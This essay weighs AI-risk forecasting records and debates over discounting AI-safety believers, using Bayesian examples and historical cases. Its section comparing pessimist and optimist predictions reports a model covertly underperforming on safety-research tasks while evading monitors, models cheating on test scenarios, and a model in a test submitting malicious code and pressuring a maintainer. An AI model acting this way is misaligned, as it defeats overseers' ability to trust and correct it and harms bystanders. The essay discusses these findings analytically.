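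The errors show no sign of running mostly in one direction, as they probably would have if fear had shaped the answers. The forecasters' clearest exaggeration was of other people's concern. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project, which has a stake in the worried side's reputation, helped write the analysis, but the scores are easy to check.

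The best-known individual success is Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story published in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years, but he was promoting a new forecast that he and Kokotajlo had worked on together. People also remember the 2021 story because it turned out well. To know how impressive it was, we would need to see the other forecasts published that year by people worried about AI.

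### Who has had to move since

Forecasts for later dates can't be scored yet, but we can see who keeps revising them and in which direction. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that in 2022 the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, while the AI experts said 2046. "Advanced AI" meant a system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner.

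The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a different panel in April and May 2026. The survey asked about a much harder achievement, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If so, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. The superforecasters' date is now earlier than the experts', and earlier than the 2060 date superforecasters had previously given for an easier achievement.

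Even this panel may underestimate how fast AI is advancing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a report on its earlier answers, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that settles half of one of these problems, the one about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported that month in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. This early progress doesn't refute a forecast that called success likely. But the panel probably didn't expect AI to get this far within a year, because a 60% chance over fifteen years is only about 6% a year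 if the yearly chance is constant.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the most common yardstick for AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR previously estimated that it doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, and found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

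The 2026 panel also forecast a stricter version of this measure, which requires success on 80% of attempts. The median forecasts were that the best model would reach three to four hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts expected eight hours by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028. If the stricter measure has also been doubling every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

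These are mostly software tasks, and a model that can do a day's programming can't necessarily do other office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the workforce.

The AI Futures Project has also been revising its dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. Then, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the contributors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the contributor with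 the shortest timelines had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The contributors also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The revision shows that the project responds to news, but it doesn't count as a success, because its forecasters no longer stand by the dates they gave at the start of the year. The November forecast is at least easy to test. If 2027 ends with no slowdown and human researchers still doing work that AI can't, the project's best-known prediction will have been wrong.

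### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Group averages say little about individuals, and many newcomers to AI safety take their estimates from one man. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, worried about this after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" appeared. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, listed two predictions that he thought had clearly failed:

- **Nanotechnology:** until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected world-changing nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and thought it would wipe out humanity by default.
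- **Building AGI:** in 2001 he thought his own small team could create an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also promoted a new programming language, Flare, as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

Garfinkel called the next three examples more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with little computing power building "a brain in a box in a basement" that would improve itself and take over. He thought the economy might then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought still had important gaps. In the mid-2010s he relied heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Several safety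 researchers have since argued that these theorems imply little about real systems. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account, although he had disowned his work from before 2003.

The nanotechnology prediction is the most informative because it resembles the current one so closely. Yudkowsky was confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and few other people agreed. Survivors will always find such forecasts wrong, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. But the technology also didn't arrive by 2010, and people could check that part of the prediction.

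The outcome of the 2008 debate looks more mixed now than it did in 2022. AI has needed vast amounts of data and computing power, as Hanson's side would suggest. But AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting this feedback, although a giant company doubling its pace is very far from what he described.

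Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples. He wrote that a fuller survey would surely make a better impression, and that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something. Such a list can show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong, but not how often, because it leaves out his successful forecasts. It also leaves out other forecasters' mistakes, so it can't show whether his record is worse than theirs.

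His conclusion holds despite this because it was modest. He argued only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has spent a long time on AI risk. He still advised them to read Yudkowsky's arguments, and thought misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo called that conclusion "transparently false" on any reasonable interpretation. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject. He argued that most other people have no embarrassing predictions because they never had the ideas that would have led them to make big claims, and that anyone who contributes to a new field will have a mixed track record. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought deference is much more useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously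 than for choosing a number.

He also warned that judging people by their record favours those who say little and those who quietly average others' opinions into their own before speaking. If readers then defer to them, original thinkers gradually lose influence.

Garfinkel answered that Ngo had conflated two questions, whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative. But he said the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now had to work out whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

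Garfinkel has the stronger argument about estimates. Someone who notices dangers before anyone else may just be easily alarmed, in which case he will also raise more false alarms. Calibration is therefore more useful than originality to a minister who needs to know how large the risk is. Ngo is right about what to read, and a safety researcher choosing a topic benefits more from originality.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

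Suppose the experts, the worried forecasters and Kokotajlo were all better than their critics at predicting AI's abilities. It is tempting to conclude that they are probably right about doom as well. But the risk depends on two estimates:

P(doom) = P(powerful AI) × P(doom if there is powerful AI)

Leaving aside the small chance that weaker AI kills everyone, the chance of AI doom is the chance that people build very capable AI multiplied by the chance that such AI would kill everyone. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores supports someone's estimate of the first probability. The second depends on what goals such systems will have and whether people can control them, which benchmark scores don't settle.

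The tournament shows how much each term contributes to the disagreement. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, though this question didn't specify the cause, and the AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. A superforecaster who now admits that they badly underestimated AI would have reason to move towards 1%, but not towards Yudkowsky's 95% or more.

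Past forecasts also don't directly show whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought catastrophe was. This counts equally against sceptics who cite superforecasters' reputation for accuracy as a reason to dismiss the danger.

Karger and colleagues noticed that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when events are less likely to embarrass them. That could be right, but someone who expects AI to be harmless until it can overpower us would also forecast nothing dramatic for years and then a great deal at once.

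The two terms aren't entirely separate. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, anyone who correctly predicted rapid progress also predicted that this protection would wear away quickly, though better protection may replace it.

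### Can events refute the case for doom?

In their November 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett and colleagues argue that the pessimists' central theory could never produce a good forecasting record, because it predicts nothing that people can check in time. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for training AI and aims to automate human work, so strict limits on AI could ruin it.

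Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give the pessimists' usual reply, that many different goals could produce friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

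The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and encouraging users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what we should expect if training gives AI alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the examples fit human drives better than alien ones.

That reply has the fault they complain about, because humans have done so many terrible things that almost any misbehaviour by an AI will resemble something a person once did. It is also less reassuring than they suggest, since drives needn't be alien to be dangerous. One reader on the EA Forum remarked that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could be a disaster too.

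Others on the forum objected to the demand for evidence. One argued that many of the risks follow logically from what a very capable system could do, and that weaker systems may not show the dangerous behaviour. When researchers do demonstrate it, the same reader added, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. The objection has some merit, but a logical argument still relies on premises about how training works, and experiments can provide evidence about those.

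Probability theory limits how far either side can explain away results. If seeing a certain behaviour would make a reader more worried, not seeing it has to make her less worried. Suppose she puts the chance of serious danger at 20%, and thinks there is a 90% chance that models will deceive their overseers if the danger is serious and a 60% chance if it isn't. Finding deception should raise her estimate of serious danger to 27%. If good tests find none, her estimate should fall to 6%. A pessimist who counts every bad result as confirmation and every good one as uninformative breaks this rule, and so does an optimist who does the reverse.

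### Where the camps expect different results

The two camps make some different predictions about what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. The table is a rough guide, and not everyone in either camp would accept every entry.

| What to watch | Pessimists expect | Optimists expect |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that companies try to fix | New forms appear as models become more capable | It keeps falling from one version to the next |
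| Work on controlling AI | Capable models start to undermine it unprompted | Models help with it as readily as with other work |
| An evaluator such as METR finding that models are able to copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown | A real possibility by 2030 | About a 1% chance by 2030 |
| Behaviour when a model doesn't suspect a test | Worse than when it does | Much the same |

Barnett and colleagues rely on the first row. They say AI became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released models, noticed problems and fixed them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that partly support this claim. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two of the most capable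 models cheated rarely, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

The pessimists have the better evidence on the second row. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers described coding work as safety research, and about 16% when they described matched work as research to make AI more capable. The model didn't mention that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, so the model may have been acting on misplaced ethical concerns rather than seeking power. Even so, developers don't fully control a model that secretly does worse work because it disapproves of the task.

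The third row comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration and concerns what models can do rather than what any model has done. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. The question doesn't close until 2030.

The fourth row is the hardest to settle. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published by the institute in October, reports a replay of the scenario in which the model was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

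Newer Claude models attacked less often, as optimists would predict. Their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, which pessimists would expect if the models behave well only when observed. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare how often old and new models attack when they don't suspect a test, but a model can suspect one without mentioning it in its output.

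## What goes wrong when the discount is applied too widely?

Checking someone's forecasts takes time, so people judge most strange ideas by who believes them. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, defended this habit in "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. The talk still reaches new readers through posts such as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

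### Visitors in funny robes

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), Cegłowski imagines people in funny robes coming to your door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years and humanity must prepare. Suppose you take what he calls the inside view and question them about the UFO, and after an hour they have completely persuaded you. On the outside view, you would notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski recommends keeping the outside view in mind, partly because he knows how persuadable he is. In his twenties, he listened to conspiracy theorists on the radio while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and sometimes pulled over because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him.

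He said that, to an outsider, people who worry about AI look much like the visitors. He said that they talk about trillions of future lives, want money urgently, and gain credibility with one another by having more outlandish ideas. He called the belief a religion in which people build their own god, and compared AI risk to string theory because nobody could test either.

A small calculation supports part of this. Suppose a thousand groups predict the end of the world and one of them is correct. The correct group has a 90% chance of persuading a listener like Cegłowski, and each of the others has a 30% chance. If a group persuades him, there is still only about a 0.3% chance that it is the correct one, so he should stay doubtful however convincing he found it.

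*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, accepts that looking like a crank is evidence against someone, but argues that it matters little once you have heard the person's arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. The reply also imagines two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that it is 5. You can mock both for being clowns, but only the second one's sum leads to a contradiction.

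This helps people who can do the calculation. Cegłowski doubted that he could always tell a good argument from a bad one, citing Alexander's essay on learned helplessness. Someone in that position needs evidence that false prophets can rarely produce. Suppose the visitors, however they are dressed, have a photograph of the UFO that any observatory can verify. If the correct group would have such a photograph 90% of the time, and each wrong group would have one only once in 10,000 times, the chance that these visitors are right rises from 0.1% to 90%.

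Cegłowski's own opening story supports this. Before the first atomic test, someone asked whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, which must have sounded as mad as claims about superintelligence. The physicists calculated the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds. That ignorance is a reason to be uncertain about AI, but not to think it safe.

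Much of his outside view is about what the belief does to people, not whether the danger is real. He introduces it by asking what kind of person the belief turns you into, and he complains that it makes technology executives grandiose and manipulative. If he is right, people should be careful about giving believers power, but we learn very little about AI from the belief's effect on executives.

Some of his technical arguments are much less convincing now. He suggested that people would have to look after a young AI for decades before it could do much, but public models can already complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. This progress doesn't affect his remarks about the robes, which never depended on how AI works.

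### Explanations that fit any belief

A social explanation helps identify false beliefs only if it fits them better than it fits true ones. Urgency, enormous stakes and appeals for money are common in doomsday cults, but American campaigns against polio in the 1940s had all three. Before counting such a feature against a warning, we need to know roughly how often correct warnings have it too.

*For the Greater Good?*, a 2020 paper about the side effects of COVID-19 policy, suggests that people who had made sacrifices during the lockdowns decided the lockdowns must be useful, because the alternative was too uncomfortable. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance. The paper compares these people to a sect that waited for a flying saucer and kept its beliefs when none came. But a restaurant owner whose business had failed in the lockdown would have just as strong a motive to decide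 it was useless. Dissonance could explain either opinion, so it can't show which one is right.

### Suspicion of one side only

Confident dismissals have sometimes been badly wrong too. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The first atomic bomb exploded twelve years later. An outside view of eminent people who call a technology impossible would include cases like this.

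Cegłowski took the outside view only of the believers. He didn't ask how being a web developer fed up with Silicon Valley billionaires might have influenced his own view of a fear popular among them. Sceptics also face pressures towards dismissal, including pay, politics and the fear of looking foolish, and under Bloor's symmetry principle we should look for the same kinds of causes on both sides. A reader who discounts the believers' testimony but accepts the sceptics' in full will move closer to the sceptics without learning anything about AI.

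### One flaw with three names

Critics have many names for the ways a community can go wrong, and a reader can easily apply a separate discount for each one. In the earlier example, a reader starts at 10% and hears warnings from a hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. After allowing for the errors they share, she multiplies her odds by 9.6 and reaches 52%. Then she reads that the community suffers from groupthink, so she halves the odds. She reads that only worried people join it and halves them again, which brings her down to 21%.

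But groupthink and selection are two of the reasons the hundred people's errors were correlated, so she had already allowed for both. If she now thinks 0.3 was too low, she should raise it and recalculate. Two more halvings, for bias and status-seeking, would take her to 6%, below where she started.

### When nothing counts as evidence

Someone can also become so suspicious that they dismiss all evidence of danger. They might say that Hinton fell for the hype when he became worried in 2023, after decades of work on neural networks. If an experiment shows a model misbehaving, they say that worried people designed it. If a survey finds that many academics are concerned, they say that the hype has reached academics too. Any one of these explanations might be right. But a person who always has one ready treats every observation as equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, so no evidence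 can change their estimate. Critics make the same complaint about Yudkowsky's theory.

When Sempere decided to give weak or fuzzy arguments less weight, he accepted that some of them must be correct. But he also said what would still persuade him. Anyone who discounts heavily could do the same, preferably in writing and before the next result comes out.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Astronomers who warned about asteroids were laughed at for years. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson described the danger in 1941, nine years after the discovery of the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit. In the late 1960s, engineering students at MIT worked out what to do if an asteroid were heading for Earth, but their study "led nowhere", according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998). Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth-object programme, recalled that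 "people would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" (reprinted in *From Amnesia To Armageddon*, The Dish, 2013). As late as 2003, Stefan Michalowski, an OECD official, called this "giggle factor" the field's biggest barrier (*'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, Lyman, 2003).

People also had grounds for suspecting the astronomers' motives. Chapman, an astronomer himself, asked whether governments would respond to the public's concerns or to organisations that stood to gain from big scientific or military projects. He made a point of saying he had received no funding to study the subject. A critic could have plausibly argued that astronomers wanted telescopes and weapons designers wanted work, but those motives would not have affected the number of asteroids.

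Evidence that people could check changed their minds. Geologists showed that several craters on Earth came from impacts. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez used a thin layer of iridium in Italian rock to argue that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, and one collision made a fireball five miles wide. According to Newsweek's *Planning Planetary Defense Against Asteroids* (2014), the collisions alarmed Congress into funding a search for similar dangers to the Earth. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* recounts that NASA formally took on responsibility for planetary defence in 2016. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos to change its orbit. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) had described the planned test six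 weeks earlier.

No asteroid has destroyed a city since the warnings began, but that doesn't show that the people who laughed at them were right. The astronomers had warned of a small risk. Chapman put the chance of being hit by an object more than a kilometre wide at about one in a thousand per century, so a few quiet decades were to be expected.

### Climate change and COVID-19

Critics of climate science have used both of the usual explanations, religious feeling and money. In 2003 the novelist Michael Crichton described environmentalism as a religion with an Eden, a fall from grace and a judgement day. In 2011 Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, said that a substantial number of scientists had manipulated data to keep money coming in for their projects. Some environmentalists probably do find in their cause what other people find in church, and climate scientists do need grants. But the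 Earth has warmed much as the scientists said it would. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for the actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

Some of the people who worry about AI also worried early about COVID-19. In mid-February 2020, when American health officials were calling the immediate risk to the public low, the technology site Recode ran a story about the tech industry's fear of the new virus, headlined "No handshakes, please". On 28 February, the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke", which used Latané and Darley's experiment to argue that people weren't preparing because nobody around them looked worried. Within weeks, governments had closed schools across much of the world.

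This counts slightly in favour of the community's judgement. How much it counts depends on how often its members have also been alarmed by outbreaks that turned out to be minor, because people who are easily frightened will react early to every real emergency.

### The Millerites and *The Population Bomb*

In other cases, suspicion would have served people well. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands of people believed the prediction, and some left their crops in the fields. *When Rituals Fail* reports that many members left the movement after the date passed without Christ's return, which became known as the Great Disappointment. A neighbour who couldn't follow Miller's arithmetic, but knew that every earlier preacher who set a date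 had been wrong, would have been right to doubt him and harvest as usual.

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and the world's population has more than doubled since the book came out. A suspicious reader could have pointed out that people had been predicting mass famine since Thomas Malthus in 1798, and that the prediction had made Ehrlich a television celebrity.

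The same reader might have been wrong about Norman Borlaug, whose high-yielding wheat helped prevent the famines. MIRI asks us to suppose that Borlaug had predicted he would save a billion lives. Almost nobody in history could have said that truthfully, so he would have looked like a crank on the outside view. The outside view would therefore have been right about the pessimist but wrong about Borlaug on the same question.

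We know how all these stories ended, so anybody can choose the ones that suit them. Someone who believes in AI doom will mention asteroids, and someone who doesn't will mention Miller. In a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun listed things that people had feared for no good reason, including the printing press and trains. He could instead have listed fears that proved justified, such as those about airships and leaded petrol.

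A fairer test would start with all the catastrophes people predicted in, say, 1970. Judges who didn't know the outcomes would rate how much each group of believers resembled a cult, and researchers would then check whether the ratings separated the false predictions from the true ones. We would still learn little about predictions of human extinction, because none can have come true if people are alive to study them.

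### The trouble with *When Prophecy Fails*

People who expect believers to cling to a failed prophecy often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who thought aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She said they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined her group by pretending to believe.

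In their account, the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that her followers had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. The members then called the newspapers and eagerly began spreading the word. The psychologists concluded that people who are deeply committed to a belief and have the support of fellow believers may respond to disproof by trying to convert others. A critic could easily tell the same story about AI safety researchers each time one of their predicted dates passes.

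*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's papers, some newly available, and with magazines of the time. Kelly found that the group had been looking for converts for months before the prophecy failed. One leading follower, Charles Laughead, had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says apparently none of them printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September 1954. After the prophecy failed, the group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings never defend the prediction.

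Kelly also found that the observers had influenced the group. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers didn't come, he made a sarcastic remark about one of Martin's messages and went outside, then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the authors and their observers made up a third of the group.

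Kelly concludes that Festinger and his co-authors knew their main claims were false. Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, accept that he may be right about the distortions, but they don't think he has shown intent. They quote notes in which Riecken avoided giving the group messages or told members that he didn't receive any. They also point out that Riecken made his sarcastic remark at about four in the morning, when he may just have been tired and irritable. They think Kelly reads ambiguous documents in light of his own theory, which is what he accuses Festinger of doing.

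They are probably right about intent, because researchers who fool themselves can leave much the same notes as researchers who lie. But Kelly's evidence that the group recruited before its prophecy failed and fell apart afterwards comes largely from letters and magazines, and it holds whatever the authors intended. He adds that researchers who later studied other groups with failed prophecies, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly didn't find the surge in recruitment.

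The theory of cognitive dissonance may well still be right. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that flaws in one study don't undermine the concept as much as Kelly seems to think, and that Kelly could have paid more attention to how Martin's belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly answers that the book was about a particular prophecy, and that believing in UFOs is not the same as believing in the flood.

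Rationalists had relied on the book too. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum post about Kelly's paper, notes that Yudkowsky used the book as a source for his essay on evaporative cooling. A group's average opinion still becomes more extreme when its moderates leave, but Martin's followers no longer look like a good example. The post also suggests that if Kelly is right, Festinger behaved rather like the believers in his theory, because he made a dramatic prediction and stood by it when events contradicted it.

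For almost seventy years, many scholars repeated a memorable story about gullible people without checking it. Kelly thinks a postcard to Martin could have exposed it decades ago. Stories about Berkeley group houses and secret networks of funders are also factual claims, and people who want them to be true should check them with particular care.

### What each mistake costs

How suspicious we should be depends partly on what happens if we are wrong. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*, a review of errors in judging medical treatments, gives the example of one of our ancestors digging for tubers when a stick breaks behind her. If she jumps into a tree and there was no predator, she has wasted a few calories, but if she stays to check and there was one, she dies. She should therefore jump even if a predator is unlikely.

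The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that a warning is true, L the loss if the disaster happens, r the share of the danger that some action would remove, and C the cost of the action. On average, the action is worth taking if

p × r × L > C, which means that p > C / (r × L)

The table applies this to two responses to AI risk. It sets the loss at 1,000 units, and the other figures are equally invented.

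| Response | Cost | Share of danger removed | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring models | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Halting development for many years | 100 | 50% | 20% |

With these figures, a reader whose estimate falls from 30% to 10% because of a sociological discount should stop supporting the halt but keep supporting the tests. A fall from 60% to 30% would not change either decision.

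Searching for asteroids was a cheap enough response to the risk that even someone who found the whole idea funny could have supported it. In a statement reproduced on a NASA page, a committee of the US House of Representatives said in the early 1990s that the chance of a large impact was extremely small, but that preparing was "only prudent" because the consequences would be so large. Chapman estimated that the risk averages out at hundreds of deaths a year worldwide. NASA was spending about $2 million a year on its search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. If the risk is 300 deaths a year and the search eventually helps to prevent a tenth of them, it costs about $67,000 per life saved, not counting the cost of deflecting any asteroids.

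MIRI argues that if making AI safe turns out to be easy, we will have lost very little by starting early, but if it turns out to be hard, we will lose a lot by starting late. That argument is convincing for research, but not for every policy that frightened people might demand, because acting on a false warning can do terrible harm. Fear of overpopulation, which Ehrlich's book had helped to spread, was part of the background when India's government sterilised millions of people between 1975 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force.

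False alarms also make people less likely to listen next time. In March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning a day later, after it had made headlines around the world. Chapman worried that his profession would look like Chicken Little when it one day had a real impact to announce.

Cegłowski had a good reason to distrust this kind of calculation. If L includes trillions of people who might live in the future, the threshold falls almost to zero, so almost any warning would justify almost any sacrifice. He remembered hearing a similar argument under communism, when everything was broken and the excuse was that the world had to be fixed first. One safeguard is to estimate p separately from L, because high stakes can justify acting on a small probability without being evidence that the probability is higher.

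### How far a discount can go

Each of the four failures suggests a limit on the discount, and a formula can combine them. Suppose a reader multiplies her odds by three numbers. B is the likelihood ratio of the believers' testimony, S is that of the sceptics' testimony, and E is that of the evidence she can check herself, such as experiments that other teams have repeated. The discount is a number d between 0 and 1, which says how much of the testimony's weight survives:

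odds after = odds before × (B × S)ᵈ × E

She takes all the testimony at face value if d is 1 and ignores it if d is 0. Say she starts at 10%, with B = 6, S = 1/3 and E = 2.

| What she does | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Accepts all the testimony (d = 1) | 31% |
| Discounts both sides by half (d = 0.5) | 24% |
| Ignores all testimony (d = 0) | 18% |
| Ignores only the believers | 7% |

She applies d only once. If she learns that the community has another social failing, she should lower d only if that failing makes the testimony less informative than she had already assumed.

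Using d on both sides means asking the same questions about both, and the answers may differ. She could reasonably discount the two sides differently if one side's members had mostly copied their views from a single person and the other side's hadn't, but not just because the believers look strange.

The discount shouldn't apply to the evidence itself, because its value doesn't depend on whether the people who found it live together or go to the Solstice. In practice, the line between evidence and testimony is less sharp. When a worried researcher reports that a model tried to deceive its testers, readers at first have only the researcher's word, which they can discount. Once the transcripts are public and a team with different sympathies has got the same result, the finding depends much less on the researcher's word, so there is much less to discount.

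In this example, even a reader who trusts nobody's testimony should end up at 18%, the figure that her prior and the checkable evidence support. Without that evidence, she would end up at her prior, 10%. The reader who ended up at 7% had no evidence that such warnings are more likely when AI is safe, and got there only by ignoring one side's testimony.
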